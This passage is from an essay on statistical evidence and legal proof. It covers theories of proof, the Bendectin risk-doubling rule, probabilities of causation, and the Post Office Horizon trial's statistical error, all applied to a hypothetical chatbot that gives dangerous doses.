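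Smith accepts that the test conflicts with the courts and leaves open whether this counts against the convictions or the test. Sensitivity fits the convictions better, because if the suspect left the sample while committing the crime, then without the crime there would probably have been no match.

Enoch and colleagues ask why the law should take special care to avoid mistakes that call for explanation, when other mistakes do just as much harm. Gardiner answers that a court wrongs an innocent defendant if all it can say afterwards is "you win some, you lose some". This is persuasive when the defendant is in prison, but less so in a claim for compensation, where an injured plaintiff who loses because the evidence is statistical could make the same complaint.

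### Knowledge and relevant alternatives

A more direct explanation is that a court should find against someone only if it knows that the person is liable, and bare statistics can't provide that knowledge. The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge. In its simplest form, this rule would be too strict, because civil courts often have to decide without knowing what happened. It would also mean that no mistaken verdict ever met the standard of proof, since nobody can know something false.

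In Moss's version, courts can know probabilities, so a civil court needs to know only that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable. Michael Blome-Tillmann, whose argument Ross sets out, proposes instead that in a civil case the probability that the court knows the defendant is at fault must exceed one half. The spectator at the stadium is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, but if a headcount can't give anyone knowledge of what one spectator did, the probability that the court knows he is a gatecrasher is zero.

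Ross objects that rules about what individuals may believe don't carry over to courts. Suppose someone finds a confidential file with DNA evidence that there is a 999,999 in a million chance their new neighbour is a serial killer. They may not strictly know that he is a killer, but they can hedge by not giving him a spare key and declining to go hiking with him. A court can't hedge, because if it doesn't find that something happened, the law treats it as not having happened. So even if a statistic justifies only the belief that the defendant is probably liable, it doesn't follow that the court should act as if the defendant weren't liable.

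Clayton Littlejohn, who also ties proof to knowledge, argues against criminal convictions based on statistics alone because punishment expresses blame, and it is wrong to blame people without a reasonable belief that they did it. But an order to pay compensation need not express blame, so his argument gives much less reason to reject statistics in a civil claim like the organiser's or the poisoned user's.

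Gardiner's *The Reasonable and the Relevant* starts from the theory that a person knows something when the evidence rules out all the relevant ways of being wrong. Someone who sees a zebra at the zoo doesn't normally have to rule out that it is a painted mule. In the legal version, evidence meets a standard of proof when it rules out the possibilities of error relevant under that standard. In the stadium case, the obvious possibility of error is that the spectator was one of the ten who paid, and the headcount doesn't rule that out.

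The answer then depends on what makes a possibility relevant. If a possibility becomes irrelevant when it is improbable enough, a very rare DNA profile can be enough for a conviction, but so can a headcount in a large enough crowd. If probability has no bearing on relevance, a coincidental match may remain a relevant possibility however rare the profile is.

One response is to treat a possibility as relevant when someone has a specific reason to raise it. This fits *R v Watters* (2000), an appeal that Ross discusses, where the DNA evidence did not rule out the defendant's brother and the defence had raised that possibility. But this test leaves much to the court's judgement, and a gatecrasher's lawyer can always mention the people who paid. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* sets three requirements for a theory of this kind and argues that Gardiner's account does not meet all three, and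 nor do two accounts based on risk, one of which uses normalcy.

### When several statistics point the same way

Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, adds evidence to the Blue Bus case, with the shares again at 75% for Blue and 25% for Red. The bus left tyre marks that only one brand of tyre makes, and 90% of Blue's buses have that brand, compared with 5% of Red's. Police also find a hubcap in the road, of a type that 96% of Blue's buses have and 2% of Red's. If having the tyre and having the hubcap are independent within each fleet, the odds multiply:

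odds that the bus was Blue's = 75/25 × 90/5 × 96/2 = 3 × 18 × 48 = 2,592

Odds of 2,592 to 1 correspond to a probability of 99.96%. Each piece of evidence depends on a proportion of a fleet, yet it is hard to accept that the victim should get nothing. If anyone still has doubts, more evidence of the same kind can be added. If several statistics together can justify a verdict, the problem with a single market share can't simply be that it is statistical.

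Ross thinks all the main accounts struggle with this case, and argues that sensitivity does so because the evidence would be the same if a Red bus had caused the accident. That seems wrong, because sensitivity depends on what would most probably have happened, and only one Red bus in 1,000 would have both the tyre and the hubcap. If the bus had been Red's, police would almost certainly have found different evidence. The marks and the hubcap are also traces of the bus itself, so Thomson could count them as individualised evidence.

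The case is a more serious problem for normic support. If the culprit was the one Red bus in 1,000 with both parts, that would be a coincidence needing no special explanation. This evidence would therefore seem to fail Smith's test at 99.96%, while a witness who is right 70% of the time would pass. Knowledge accounts have a similar problem. If nobody can know that a ticket has lost one huge lottery, it is unclear why anyone could know that three tickets have lost three small ones.

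Ross suspects that these reactions have a psychological cause. Experiments suggest that jurors decide cases by fitting the evidence into a story, and a bus that skids and sheds a hubcap makes a better story than a market share. If that is the only difference, people should distrust their feeling that the combined statistics are enough. But a witness's account also makes a better story than a market share, so the same explanation casts doubt on the preference for witnesses that started the debate.

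In *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, Ross argues that bare statistics are sometimes enough, depending partly on how much harm refusing them would do. Suppose 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner stood aside. Acquitting them all would do the legal system fairly little harm because such cases are rare, while convicting all 100 would mean knowingly punishing an innocent person. Refusing to convict on DNA alone would do much more harm, because DNA is sometimes the only evidence in sexual assaults by strangers. In civil cases, Ross thinks it can be reasonable for a bus company with a dominant market share to bear the loss, unless the practice would predictably treat one company unfairly. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, goes further, arguing that statistics alone should be able to support a verdict in both civil and criminal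 trials.

### The failure rate and the log

The chatbot's 2% failure rate is far too low to be proof by itself, so the accounts matter only once other figures raise the probability. On the more favourable assumptions in the opening example, 1,000 of the 1,098 poisoned users, or 91%, had received a dangerous answer. A legal probabilist would accept that as proof of the output link. The other accounts give different reasons for rejecting it and for preferring a log of the conversation.

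| Account | The 91% figure | A log that shows a dangerous dose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | It would be the same if the chatbot had given this user a safe dose. | It would probably show a safe dose if the chatbot had given one. |
| Normic support | The user may just be one of the 98 who overdosed for another reason. | If the chatbot gave a safe dose, something must explain the record, such as a software fault. |
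| Knowledge | It gives the court only odds, as in a lottery. | It can give the court knowledge, as a newspaper's lottery results can. |
| Relevant alternatives | It doesn't rule out that the user is one of the 98. | It rules out a safe answer, unless there is reason to doubt the record. |

The failure rate is instead good evidence that the chatbot makes this mistake in about 2% of such conversations. If the true rate had been 10%, a test of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly have produced far more than 20 failures. The measured rate is therefore sensitive to how the chatbot generally behaves, but not to what it told one user. It is harder to say whether a rate from rerunning that user's own conversation would be better evidence of what the chatbot told them.

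The accounts also disagree about some logs. Suppose the company's software saves the model's first draft, and a filter usually corrects dangerous doses before the user sees them. In this conversation the filter failed, so the user did receive the dangerous dose in the log. The log is insensitive, because it would look the same if the filter had worked. A court that has never heard of the filter still has normic support for finding that the user received the dose, but loses it when an engineer explains how the system works. Under a relevant-alternatives account, the court must likewise rule out the possibility that the filter worked once the engineer has testified. On a knowledge account, the court probably lacked knowledge even before the testimony.

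A court that required sensitive evidence would have to ask how the company made the log before relying on it, whereas under Smith's test it could accept the log until someone gave a reason to doubt it.

Logs can be incomplete or misleading. If the company keeps only the last 20 messages, a log without a dangerous dose doesn't show that the chatbot never gave one. If the missing messages were about a horse, a dose that looks dangerous may have been correct.

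Even a complete log can only make a conclusion probable. Users can edit screenshots, companies can alter records, and software can save a conversation under the wrong account. Suppose logs capture 99% of dangerous answers, but such errors make one safe conversation in 1,000 look dangerous. In a million conversations, 20,000 of them dangerous, 19,800 logs would correctly show a dangerous dose and 980 would wrongly show one. A log that showed a dangerous dose would be right about 95% of the time.

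If the chatbot gave dangerous doses in only 0.02% of conversations, there would be 198 correct records of a dangerous dose and about 1,000 false ones, so a log showing a dangerous dose would be right only about 17% of the time. Each false record would still have an explanation, so the log might provide normic support for a claim that was probably false. Smith recognises that the same could happen with eyewitnesses, who can be misled in many different ways, and treats this as a reason to require a probability threshold as well as normic support. So although the chatbot's failure rate can't prove the user's case alone, it helps to determine how far a court can trust the log.

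## The Bendectin litigation: from a raised risk to a probability of causation

Even if a log proves that the chatbot told the user a dangerous dose, the user still has to prove that the answer caused the overdose, because some people who get a dangerous answer would have overdosed anyway. Courts faced the same problem earlier in lawsuits over drugs. Medical records can prove that a patient took a drug, but the illness usually also occurs in people who never took it.

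Between 1957 and 1982, doctors prescribed Bendectin for morning sickness to about 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with limb reduction defects (incomplete arms, legs, fingers or toes), and their families sued the maker, Merrell Dow. The case is best known for the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling on how federal judges should screen scientific testimony. The Court then sent the case back to a federal appeals court, which had to decide whether the families' experts could help prove that Bendectin had caused the two children's injuries.

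Judge Alex Kozinski, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), accepted that statistics can prove causation even when nobody knows the mechanism. If 50 people who ate at the same restaurant fall ill overnight, the food was probably bad, even if none is left to test. But about one baby in a thousand has a limb defect without any exposure to Bendectin, and nobody could tell what had caused the defect in a given child. Some of the families' experts had reanalysed published studies, none of which had reported a link, and others relied on animal tests or on the drug's chemical structure. Only one expert testified that Bendectin had caused these children's defects, and Kozinski found no scientific basis for that opinion. The other experts said only that the drug can cause such defects, which is general causation.

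California law required the families to show that Bendectin had more likely than not caused the injuries. Kozinski wrote that, in statistical terms, they had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, from one birth in a thousand to more than two. None of their experts claimed that, and the families lost.

### Where the number two comes from

Take two groups of the same size, one exposed to a drug and one not, and suppose the risk ratio is RR. For every harm in the unexposed group there are RR harms in the exposed group. One of those would have happened anyway, and the other RR − 1 are in excess. The excess share of the harms among exposed people is therefore:

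excess share = (RR − 1) / RR = 1 − 1/RR

The excess share is the fraction of harms among exposed people above the number expected without the exposure. It is one third when the risk ratio is 1.5, one half when it is 2, and two thirds when it is 3. If the exposure caused the excess harms and no others, and nothing sets the plaintiff apart from the other exposed people who were harmed, the excess share is the probability that the exposure caused the plaintiff's harm. That probability exceeds one half when the risk ratio exceeds 2.

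Schachtman Law's blog post *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists several other American courts that have used the same threshold, mostly in cases about breast implants. The rule can also help plaintiffs. In *Cooper*, a case about the diabetes drug Actos that Schachtman Law quotes elsewhere, an expert relied on studies in which the drug multiplied the rate of bladder cancer by 2.54 to 6.97. The court held that such studies were admissible to prove that the drug had caused a particular person's cancer.

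A sharp threshold unavoidably produces some odd results. If the risk ratio is 1.9, the drug caused the injuries of 90 of every 190 injured people, but all 190 lose their cases. If it is 2.1, the drug caused the injuries of 110 of every 210, and all 210 win. Kozinski acknowledged in a footnote that some people injured by a drug would go uncompensated, but he thought compensating every plaintiff would be unfair to the defendant, because most of them would have been injured anyway.

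In the poisoning case, the rule gives the user a much stronger argument on the harm link than on the output link. Under the less favourable assumptions in the opening example, only 17% of poisoned users had received a dangerous answer. But users who were told a dangerous dose were poisoned ten times as often as other users. If this user can prove from a log that they were told one, the risk ratio is 10 and the excess share is 90%.

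That figure depends on the two groups being otherwise alike. People who ask about unusually large doses may be more likely to get a dangerous answer and also more likely to overdose regardless of what the chatbot tells them. This is confounding, where some other factor affects both the exposure and the harm. In the example, 20 of the 20,000 people who were told a dangerous dose were poisoned, and the calculation assumes two of them would have been poisoned anyway. If the true number is ten, the probability falls from 90% to 50%.

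### Harms that come early

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in the late 1980s that the excess share can understate the share of harms an exposure caused, even in a perfect study. The excess share includes only additional cases, but an exposure can also hasten or worsen a case that would have happened anyway.

Suppose 100 people in an unexposed group develop a disease, ten at each age from 51 to 60. In an exposed group of the same size, the exposure brings every case forward by a year, so ten people fall ill at each age from 50 to 59. By age 60 both groups have 100 cases, so the risk ratio is 1 and the excess share is zero, even though each of the 100 exposed people lost a year of health because of the exposure.

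The manual that American judges use for scientific evidence has become more cautious about the doubling rule. Courts cited its 1994 edition for the threshold of 2. The third edition's *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) described epidemiology as dealing with general causation, not specific causation. That edition also gave hastened disease as an example of when a doubled risk doesn't yield a reliable probability of causation. Much of the guide carries over into the current fourth edition (National Academies, 2025), according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*. The National Academies' introduction to the current scientific guides also treats epidemiology as the study of groups, so a judge who starts from it would need a further argument to apply a risk ratio to one plaintiff.

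*ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (Schachtman Law, 2015) objects that epidemiologists can deal with hastening by measuring the risk within set periods after exposure. That works in some cases, but not in the example above. The exposed group has an excess of cases only at age 50. At every age from 51 to 59, ten people fall ill in each group, so the risk ratio is about 1 in the years when 90 of the 100 exposed people fall ill.

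Hastening matters little for Bendectin, because a baby either has a limb defect at birth or doesn't. It could matter more for a chatbot. If a dangerous answer turned a mild overdose into a severe one, a study that counted overdoses without recording their severity would miss the effect.

### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the but-for test a mathematical form called the probability of necessity, which is another name for the probability of causation. It is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the exposure, given that both the exposure and the harm happened. Researchers can't measure it directly, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure. But the harm rates in exposed and unexposed groups limit what it can be.

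Suppose three in 1,000 exposed people and one in 1,000 unexposed people are harmed, with no confounding. At most one person per 1,000 would be harmed whether or not they were exposed, because only one in 1,000 is harmed without exposure. So the exposure must have caused at least two of the three harms in the exposed group, and the probability of necessity is at least 67%. It could be as high as 100% if the exposure would have protected the one person harmed without it. Then nobody would be harmed both with and without exposure, so the exposure would have caused all three harms.

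Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, give the general limits. With no confounding and a risk ratio of at least 1:

1 − 1/RR ≤ probability of necessity ≤ the smaller of 1 and P(no harm if unexposed) / P(harm if exposed)

The lower limit is the excess share. The upper limit is usually 100%, and falls below that only when the harm is common. If 600 in 1,000 people are harmed without the exposure, it can cause harm only to the other 400, so it can't have caused more than 400 of the 800 harms in the last row of this table.

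| Harmed per 1,000 exposed | Harmed per 1,000 unexposed | Risk ratio | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 67% to 100% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 33% to 100% |
| 800 | 600 | 1.33 | 25% to 50% |

If there is no confounding, a risk ratio above 2 proves that causation is more likely than not, and Tian and Pearl call the courts' use of this threshold conservative. A ratio below 2 is not evidence against causation, although Kozinski wrote that it "actually tends to disprove legal causation". A ratio of 1.5, for example, is compatible with any probability of causation from 33% to 100%. A plaintiff with only that evidence may still deserve to lose for failing to prove causation, because the burden of proof is on the plaintiff and the range includes values below 50%.

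The excess share gives the exact probability only if the exposure never prevents the harm in anyone. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It seems reasonable for Bendectin, since nobody in the case suggested that the drug prevented limb defects in some babies. If it holds and there is no confounding, a risk ratio of 1.5 means a probability of causation of exactly one third, and Kozinski's remark is correct.

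The assumption is much less plausible for a chatbot that gives advice. Suppose 100 in a million people would overdose without the chatbot. Its good answers prevent 60 of those overdoses, and its bad answers cause 60 new ones. There are 100 overdoses either way, so the risk ratio is 1, even though the chatbot caused 60% of the overdoses among its users. The user can largely avoid this problem by treating the dangerous answer, rather than the chatbot as a whole, as the exposure. That requires a log or some other proof of what the chatbot told people.

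When confounding is possible, observational data alone put no limits on the probability of necessity. This is a problem for studies of social media, whose users decide how much to use it. Adding data from an experiment can help a great deal. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who chose to take a certain drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 in 1,000 who didn't. The excess share is only 12.5%, which on its own strongly favours the manufacturer. But among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, two of the 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 non-users.

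On its own, this second study suggests that the drug saves lives, but the two studies together prove Mr. A's case. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 patients would have died if none of them had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the figures, and in real studies sampling error would make the result less certain. But the example shows that an excess share from a good trial can be badly wrong about the people who chose to take a drug and died.

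An investigator who reruns an AI system also controls the exposure, so the limits for data without confounding can apply to reruns too.

### The English judges' doubts

Enid Costello worked from 1966 to 1984 at a factory in Cheshire where her employer, Greif, wrongly exposed workers to asbestos dust. Her own exposure there was very light. She died of mesothelioma in 2006. The trial judge found that asbestos in the general air gave her a 24 in a million risk of the disease, and that the factory raised this by 18%, to 28.39 in a million. The factory therefore accounted for about 15% of her total risk. Because it had not doubled her risk, the judge concluded that asbestos in the general air had caused her illness and dismissed the claim.

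The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Under the special rule from *Fairchild*, an employer is liable for mesothelioma if it materially increased the risk, and a 2006 statute makes it liable for the whole loss. So the employer, whose excess share was 15%, had to pay in full. Several of the seven judges also discussed the doubling rule, though the result didn't depend on it.

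Lord Phillips accepted the logic that a defendant who more than doubled the risk of a disease probably caused it. He saw no reason in principle why courts shouldn't use the test for some other diseases, but called a ratio just above 2 a "tenuous" basis for a finding, because the margin is so small and the data may be unreliable. He thought the test unsuitable for mesothelioma while so much about the disease was unknown. Scientists had abandoned the theory that a single fibre causes it. They believed a cell needs six or seven mutations to become malignant, and that asbestos may contribute to each. If so, fibres from the factory might have hastened a cancer that fibres from the general air had begun, and the 15% could be too low for the reason Greenland and Robins gave.

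Lord Rodger's objection would remain even if the data were perfect. He discussed an example in which 70 of 100 workers exposed to brick dust develop dermatitis if their employer provides no showers, compared with 30 if it does. One of the 70 sues. The missing showers explain 40 of the 70 cases, or 57%, but neither doctors nor statisticians can tell whether this worker is one of the 40. In Rodger's view, the worker has proved only that the missing showers *probably* caused the dermatitis, whereas the law requires proof, on the balance of probability, that they *actually* caused it. Unless a special rule applies, a court needs further evidence that isn't statistical.

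Rodger drew on a 1986 article by Steve Gold, now a co-author of the American manual's epidemiology guide. Gold distinguished the statistical probability of a fact from the strength of a judge's belief in it. Lord Dyson also thought this distinction important, but saw no reason why sufficiently strong statistics couldn't produce the belief. His view seems more convincing, because if exposure caused 999 of every 1,000 cases of a disease among exposed workers, it would be strange for a court to say it had no view about what caused the next exposed worker's disease.

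The other judges were mostly wary:

- Lady Hale wrote that risk looks forward and causation looks back, and illustrated the point with a taxi version of the Blue Bus case. Yet she also asked why judges should trust their own hunches about what is probable more than well-researched statistics.
- Lord Mance thought that the law should not treat people, or even companies, as statistics. He hoped that epidemiology would prove a case by itself only very rarely.
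- Lord Kerr warned that epidemiological evidence can carry "a false air of authority", and wanted evidence connecting the figures to the facts of the case.

The UK Supreme Court's press summary states that epidemiological evidence alone is not a satisfactory basis for findings of causation, but the judgments are less definite. Dyson expressly left the general question open, and Phillips's reasons were mainly about mesothelioma.

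In *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case, the Supreme Court of Texas adopted a version of the doubling rule. The court conceded that science could not establish what had caused one child's defect. It defended the rule as a compromise between the needs of the legal system and the limits of science, and denied that a ratio above 2 was a "litmus test". This defence is more candid than Kozinski's because it presents the threshold as a policy choice rather than a consequence of the arithmetic.

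### Narrowing the estimate to one person

A risk ratio is an average, and a plaintiff may differ from the average in ways that matter. Kozinski allowed for this in another footnote. A study might find a risk ratio of 1.5 for smoking, but a plaintiff who doesn't drink could ask for a comparison between smokers and non-smokers who don't drink either. Suppose half the people in each group drink, and the rates of a birth defect per 1,000 births are as follows:

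| | Doesn't smoke | Smokes | Risk ratio | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't drink | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 56% |
| Drinks | 4 | 5.25 | 1.31 | 24% |
| Everyone | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 33% |

Smoking adds 1.25 cases per 1,000 in both rows, but drinking causes so many other cases that the effect of smoking looks small in the overall figures. Under the doubling rule, the mother who smokes but doesn't drink passes the threshold, and the mother who does both is well below it. The Bendectin families' experts did not try to distinguish the two children from the average in this way.

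Personal details can also reveal that a drug prevents harm in some people, which an average can hide. Suppose a drug raises the rate of a harm from one to three per 1,000 in people with a certain gene, and lowers it from three to one in everyone else. If half the population has the gene, the overall rate is two per 1,000 with or without the drug, and the lower limit on the probability of necessity is zero. The limit is 67% for a plaintiff known to have the gene. It rises to 50% even for an untested plaintiff, because three in four of the harmed users have the gene and the drug caused at least two-thirds of their harms. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits from such measurements, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives them from partial knowledge of how the causes are connected.

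However, a narrower group contains fewer cases, which makes its ratio less reliable. If researchers compared 1,000 births to teetotal smokers with 1,000 births to teetotal non-smokers, they would expect about two defects in the first group and one in the second, but chance could easily produce more defects among the non-smokers' babies. Lawyers could also search through many subgroups until they found one with a ratio above or below 2, whichever helped their client. A court can guard against this search by asking whether the expert had a medical reason for choosing the subgroup before seeing the result.

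Gentry's *Damned Causation* (2022) uses this kind of narrowing as the first step of a general method. She discusses medical malpractice and leaves toxic substances aside, but the problem has the same structure. She divides people who suffered the harm into an "avoidable" class, who would have escaped it without the negligence, and an "inevitable" class, who would have suffered it anyway. The attributable risk rate is the share of these people who fall in the avoidable class. Gentry wants courts to estimate this rate for people with the plaintiff's characteristics and medical history, and to let a jury weigh it with the other evidence instead of dismissing every case where the rate is below 50%.

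Her best example against a fixed threshold is speeding. According to a study she cites, driving 1% faster raises the chance of a crash by about 2%. If that holds at higher speeds, a driver doing 90 miles an hour in a 70 zone is about 57% more likely to crash, and the excess share is only 36%. Under the doubling rule, no jury could find that speeding had caused a crash unless the driver was going at least 105. Yet juries can sensibly make that finding at 90, because a crash leaves evidence, such as skid marks, that may let an expert work out whether a slower car would have stopped in time.

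Gentry also objects to thresholds when the harm leaves no such evidence, but her argument is weaker here. Suppose a doctor negligently misses a cancer, and the patient loses a 40% chance of survival. If nothing distinguishes this patient from the 60% who would have died anyway, it is hard to see how a jury could find that the patient would probably have lived. According to a Jotwell review of her article, most American courts now award partial damages for the lost chance in such cases. The House of Lords took a stricter view in *Hotson* (1987). A boy fell from a tree, and a hospital's delay in treating him took away what the trial judge had called a 25% chance of recovery. The Lords awarded nothing for the lost chance, because the fall had probably already made the injury permanent.

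Evidence from after the exposure can change the probability much more than choosing a better subgroup can. Rodger gave the example of a patient who developed a condition immediately after taking a drug. Suppose the risk ratio is 1.5, so that among 300 patients with the condition who took the drug, the drug caused 100 cases and other things caused 200. If the condition begins within a day of the first dose in 80% of the cases the drug causes and 4% of the others, 80 of the cases that began that soon were caused by the drug and eight were not. If a patient's condition began within a day, the drug is therefore about 91% likely to have caused it, even though the drug didn't double the risk. Rodger regarded the timing as the further evidence that statistics need, but the timing is persuasive only because of another statistic, how rarely the condition begins that soon when the drug isn't the cause.

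The details of a case can also defeat a claim that the average supports. If a mother took a drug only after her baby's limbs had formed, the drug can't have stopped them from forming, however high the risk ratio. Similarly, if the poisoned user wrote "I've already taken twelve" before the chatbot recommended any dose, its answer didn't cause the user to take those twelve tablets, even if dangerous answers multiply the risk of poisoning by ten.

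## The Post Office Horizon trial: why a low error rate did not clear the software

The Bendectin families lost because they could not show that the drug raised the risk enough. A defendant can also argue that its product fails too rarely to have caused the harm. The UK's Post Office tried this argument in a lawsuit over Horizon, the accounting software it introduced in its branches in 2000.

Sub-postmasters run Post Office branches under contract. Every four or five weeks they had to compare the cash and stock in the branch with the amounts Horizon had calculated, and pay the Post Office for any shortfall. Many couldn't explain the shortfalls and blamed Horizon, but the Post Office attributed them to carelessness or crime and prosecuted hundreds of people. The law made Horizon's figures hard to dispute. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze,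 2022) explains that courts in England and Wales presume a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't.

In *Bates v Post Office*, 587 claimants sued over losses of £18.7 million. Before examining any claimant's accounts, the court had to decide whether bugs in Horizon could have caused shortfalls like theirs. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that they could, and that bugs had caused errors in branch accounts many times.

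Horizon was conventional software, not AI. Programmers wrote its instructions, and engineers could often trace a fault to its source and correct it, which is much harder with a chatbot. But the Post Office based its argument on how often Horizon was known to have failed and how many chances it had had to fail. That argument didn't depend on how the software worked, so a chatbot's developer can make it too.

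### Two chances in a million

Robert Worden, the Post Office's IT expert, started with the number of monthly accounts that all the branches had produced over 19 years:

13,560 branches × 12 months × 19 years ≈ 3 million branch-months

The claimants' branches were small, averaging 165 customer transactions a day against 439 across the network. Worden reasoned that fewer transactions give a bug fewer chances to cause an error, so he raised the 3 million to about 8 million. He then imagined a bug that had occurred 16 times in Horizon's lifetime and cost about £1,000 each time, much like one that Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, had already found.

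chance of the bug affecting a given claimant's branch in a given month = 16 / 8,000,000 = 2 in a million

With 100 such bugs, the chance would still be only about one in 5,000. To raise it to one in ten, Horizon would have needed 50,000 of them:

50,000 × 16 / 8,000,000 = 1/10

The experts had found only a handful of bugs, and Worden said that no commercial system could go live with 50,000 serious ones. He concluded that the claimants could not credibly blame Horizon for their shortfalls.

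The arithmetic is sound. Fraser questioned the way Worden added the chances of different bugs together, but adding is a very good approximation when each chance is so small, and Fraser did not rely on the point. But Worden misinterpreted the result. He had calculated the chance that a bug would affect a randomly chosen branch in a randomly chosen month, and he presented this figure as the chance that a sub-postmaster who blamed a bug for a £1,000 shortfall was right.

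In *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, the mathematician Jeremy Dawson compares this to arguing that a murder defendant is almost certainly innocent because only one person in 100,000 is murdered each year. That rate might help estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person committed the murder, but the police did not choose the defendant at random.

Lawyers call a closely related mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. UnHerd (2024) explains it through the case of Sally Clark, whom a jury convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. An expert witness had put the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million. But it is also very rare for a mother to murder two babies, and the jury needed to know which of the two rare explanations was more likely. The Court of Appeal later overturned the conviction. The rarity of bugs seemed to clear the Post Office's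 software in the same way that the rarity of two cot deaths seemed to prove Clark's guilt.

### Why the judge rejected the calculation

Fraser called Worden's method "wholly flawed". The claimants had joined the lawsuit because they said bugs had affected their accounts, so they were not a random sample of sub-postmasters. Worden had adjusted for the size of their branches but not for this.

Bugs didn't affect branches at random either. One, which Fraser called the Dalmellington bug, seems to have affected only branches with an "outreach" service, such as a mobile van or a weekly session in a village hall. Another affected only foreign currency transactions. An average over the whole network hides such differences, so the choice of reference class matters here too. If one branch in 50 has an outreach service, a bug that affects only those branches is 50 times as common among them as across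 the network. The Post Office's barrister compared being affected by a bug to being struck by lightning. Coyne, the claimants' IT expert, replied that it would be very unusual for lightning to strike the same person five times, which is how often he thought the Dalmellington bug had affected one branch.

Worden also assumed that Fujitsu had discovered all the important bugs and counted every occurrence. The Dalmellington bug went undiscovered for about five years. When Fujitsu investigated, it found 112 incidents between 2010 and 2015, but only one call about the bug to its specialist support team. An estimate of the bug's frequency based on calls to that team would have been too low by a factor of about a hundred.

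Finally, Fraser found the reasoning circular. Worden supported his conclusion by citing Horizon's "good in-service record over 18 years", but the court was trying to decide whether Horizon had such a record.

Fraser went further and said he would have refused to let any expert statistician testify, because statistics did not help with the issues before him. That seems too broad. A good statistician could have explained the error in a few minutes, and the question Worden should have asked is also about probability.

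### The chance of a bug, given a shortfall

Suppose that in every million branch-months, bugs cause two unexplained shortfalls, dishonesty causes two more, and there are no other causes. Only four of those months have an unexplained shortfall, and two of the four are due to bugs. An unexplained shortfall is therefore 50% likely to be due to a bug, even though the chance of a bug causing one at a given branch in a given month is only two in a million.

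This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *b* is the rate of unexplained shortfalls due to bugs and *d* is the rate due to everything else, then:

P(bug, given an unexplained shortfall) = b / (b + d)

The answer depends on how the two rates compare, not on how small they are. All the rates in this table are invented:

| Shortfalls from bugs, per million branch-months | Shortfalls from other causes, per million | Chance that a given shortfall is due to a bug |
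|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 2 | 18 | 10% |

In the last row, the claimant has a one in ten chance of being right. Worden thought it would take 50,000 bugs to reach that chance, but a single bug as rare as the one he imagined is enough if other causes are at most nine times as common.

The formula can also favour the Post Office. Staff miscount cash and press the wrong keys, and if such mistakes cause many more unexplained shortfalls than bugs do, most of those shortfalls are not due to bugs. Worden did not compare his figure for bugs with the rate of mistakes or theft, so his calculation could not show which explanation was more likely.

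In cross-examination, the claimants' barrister asked Worden to suppose that one person in 500,000 is called Penny Black. A party of 50 randomly chosen people would probably not include one, but it would if the host had invited only people with that name. Worden agreed that knowing how the guests were chosen "changes the whole ball game", but denied that the comparison applied to the claimants. He said that they had selected themselves years after their shortfalls, and that their decision to sue could not have caused Horizon to "rain bugs on them".

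That is true but irrelevant, because evidence can change a probability without causing anything. Dawson's example is two tossed coins. The chance that both are heads is 25%, and it rises to 50% if someone looks at the first coin and reports a head, although looking didn't affect how the coin landed.

It is harder to say how much the claimants' decision to sue should raise the probability that a bug caused their shortfalls. Suppose that nine in ten people with a shortfall due to a bug would join the lawsuit, but only three in ten of those who had stolen the money would. If the two causes are equally common, the chance that a claimant's shortfall is due to a bug rises from 50% to 75%. If thieves are just as willing to sue, it stays at 50%. To choose between these figures, a court has to decide how far it believes people who say they are honest, which is much of what the lawsuit is about. *Resolving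 disputes through computer evidence*, on the blog Bentham's Gaze, similarly argues that Worden's error can be corrected, but that the argument then becomes circular and adds little.

Ignoring a fact because it drew attention to the case would also be a mistake. Dawid (2008), in *statistics and law*, discusses a proposal to disregard the first death in the Clark case for that reason. Dawid points out that under this principle, courts could never convict anyone on the evidence that had led to the arrest. A shortfall can similarly be both the reason for a dispute and evidence in it, as long as nobody counts it twice.

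### Could the known bugs account for the losses?

Worden's figure of 50,000 bugs assumed that their effects were spread evenly over the whole network. If every affected sub-postmaster had later joined the lawsuit, 37 bugs that each occurred 16 times would have been enough to give all 587 claimants one shortfall each. But some of those affected would not have sued, and some claimants had several shortfalls, so more than 37 bugs would have been needed, though not necessarily anywhere near 50,000.

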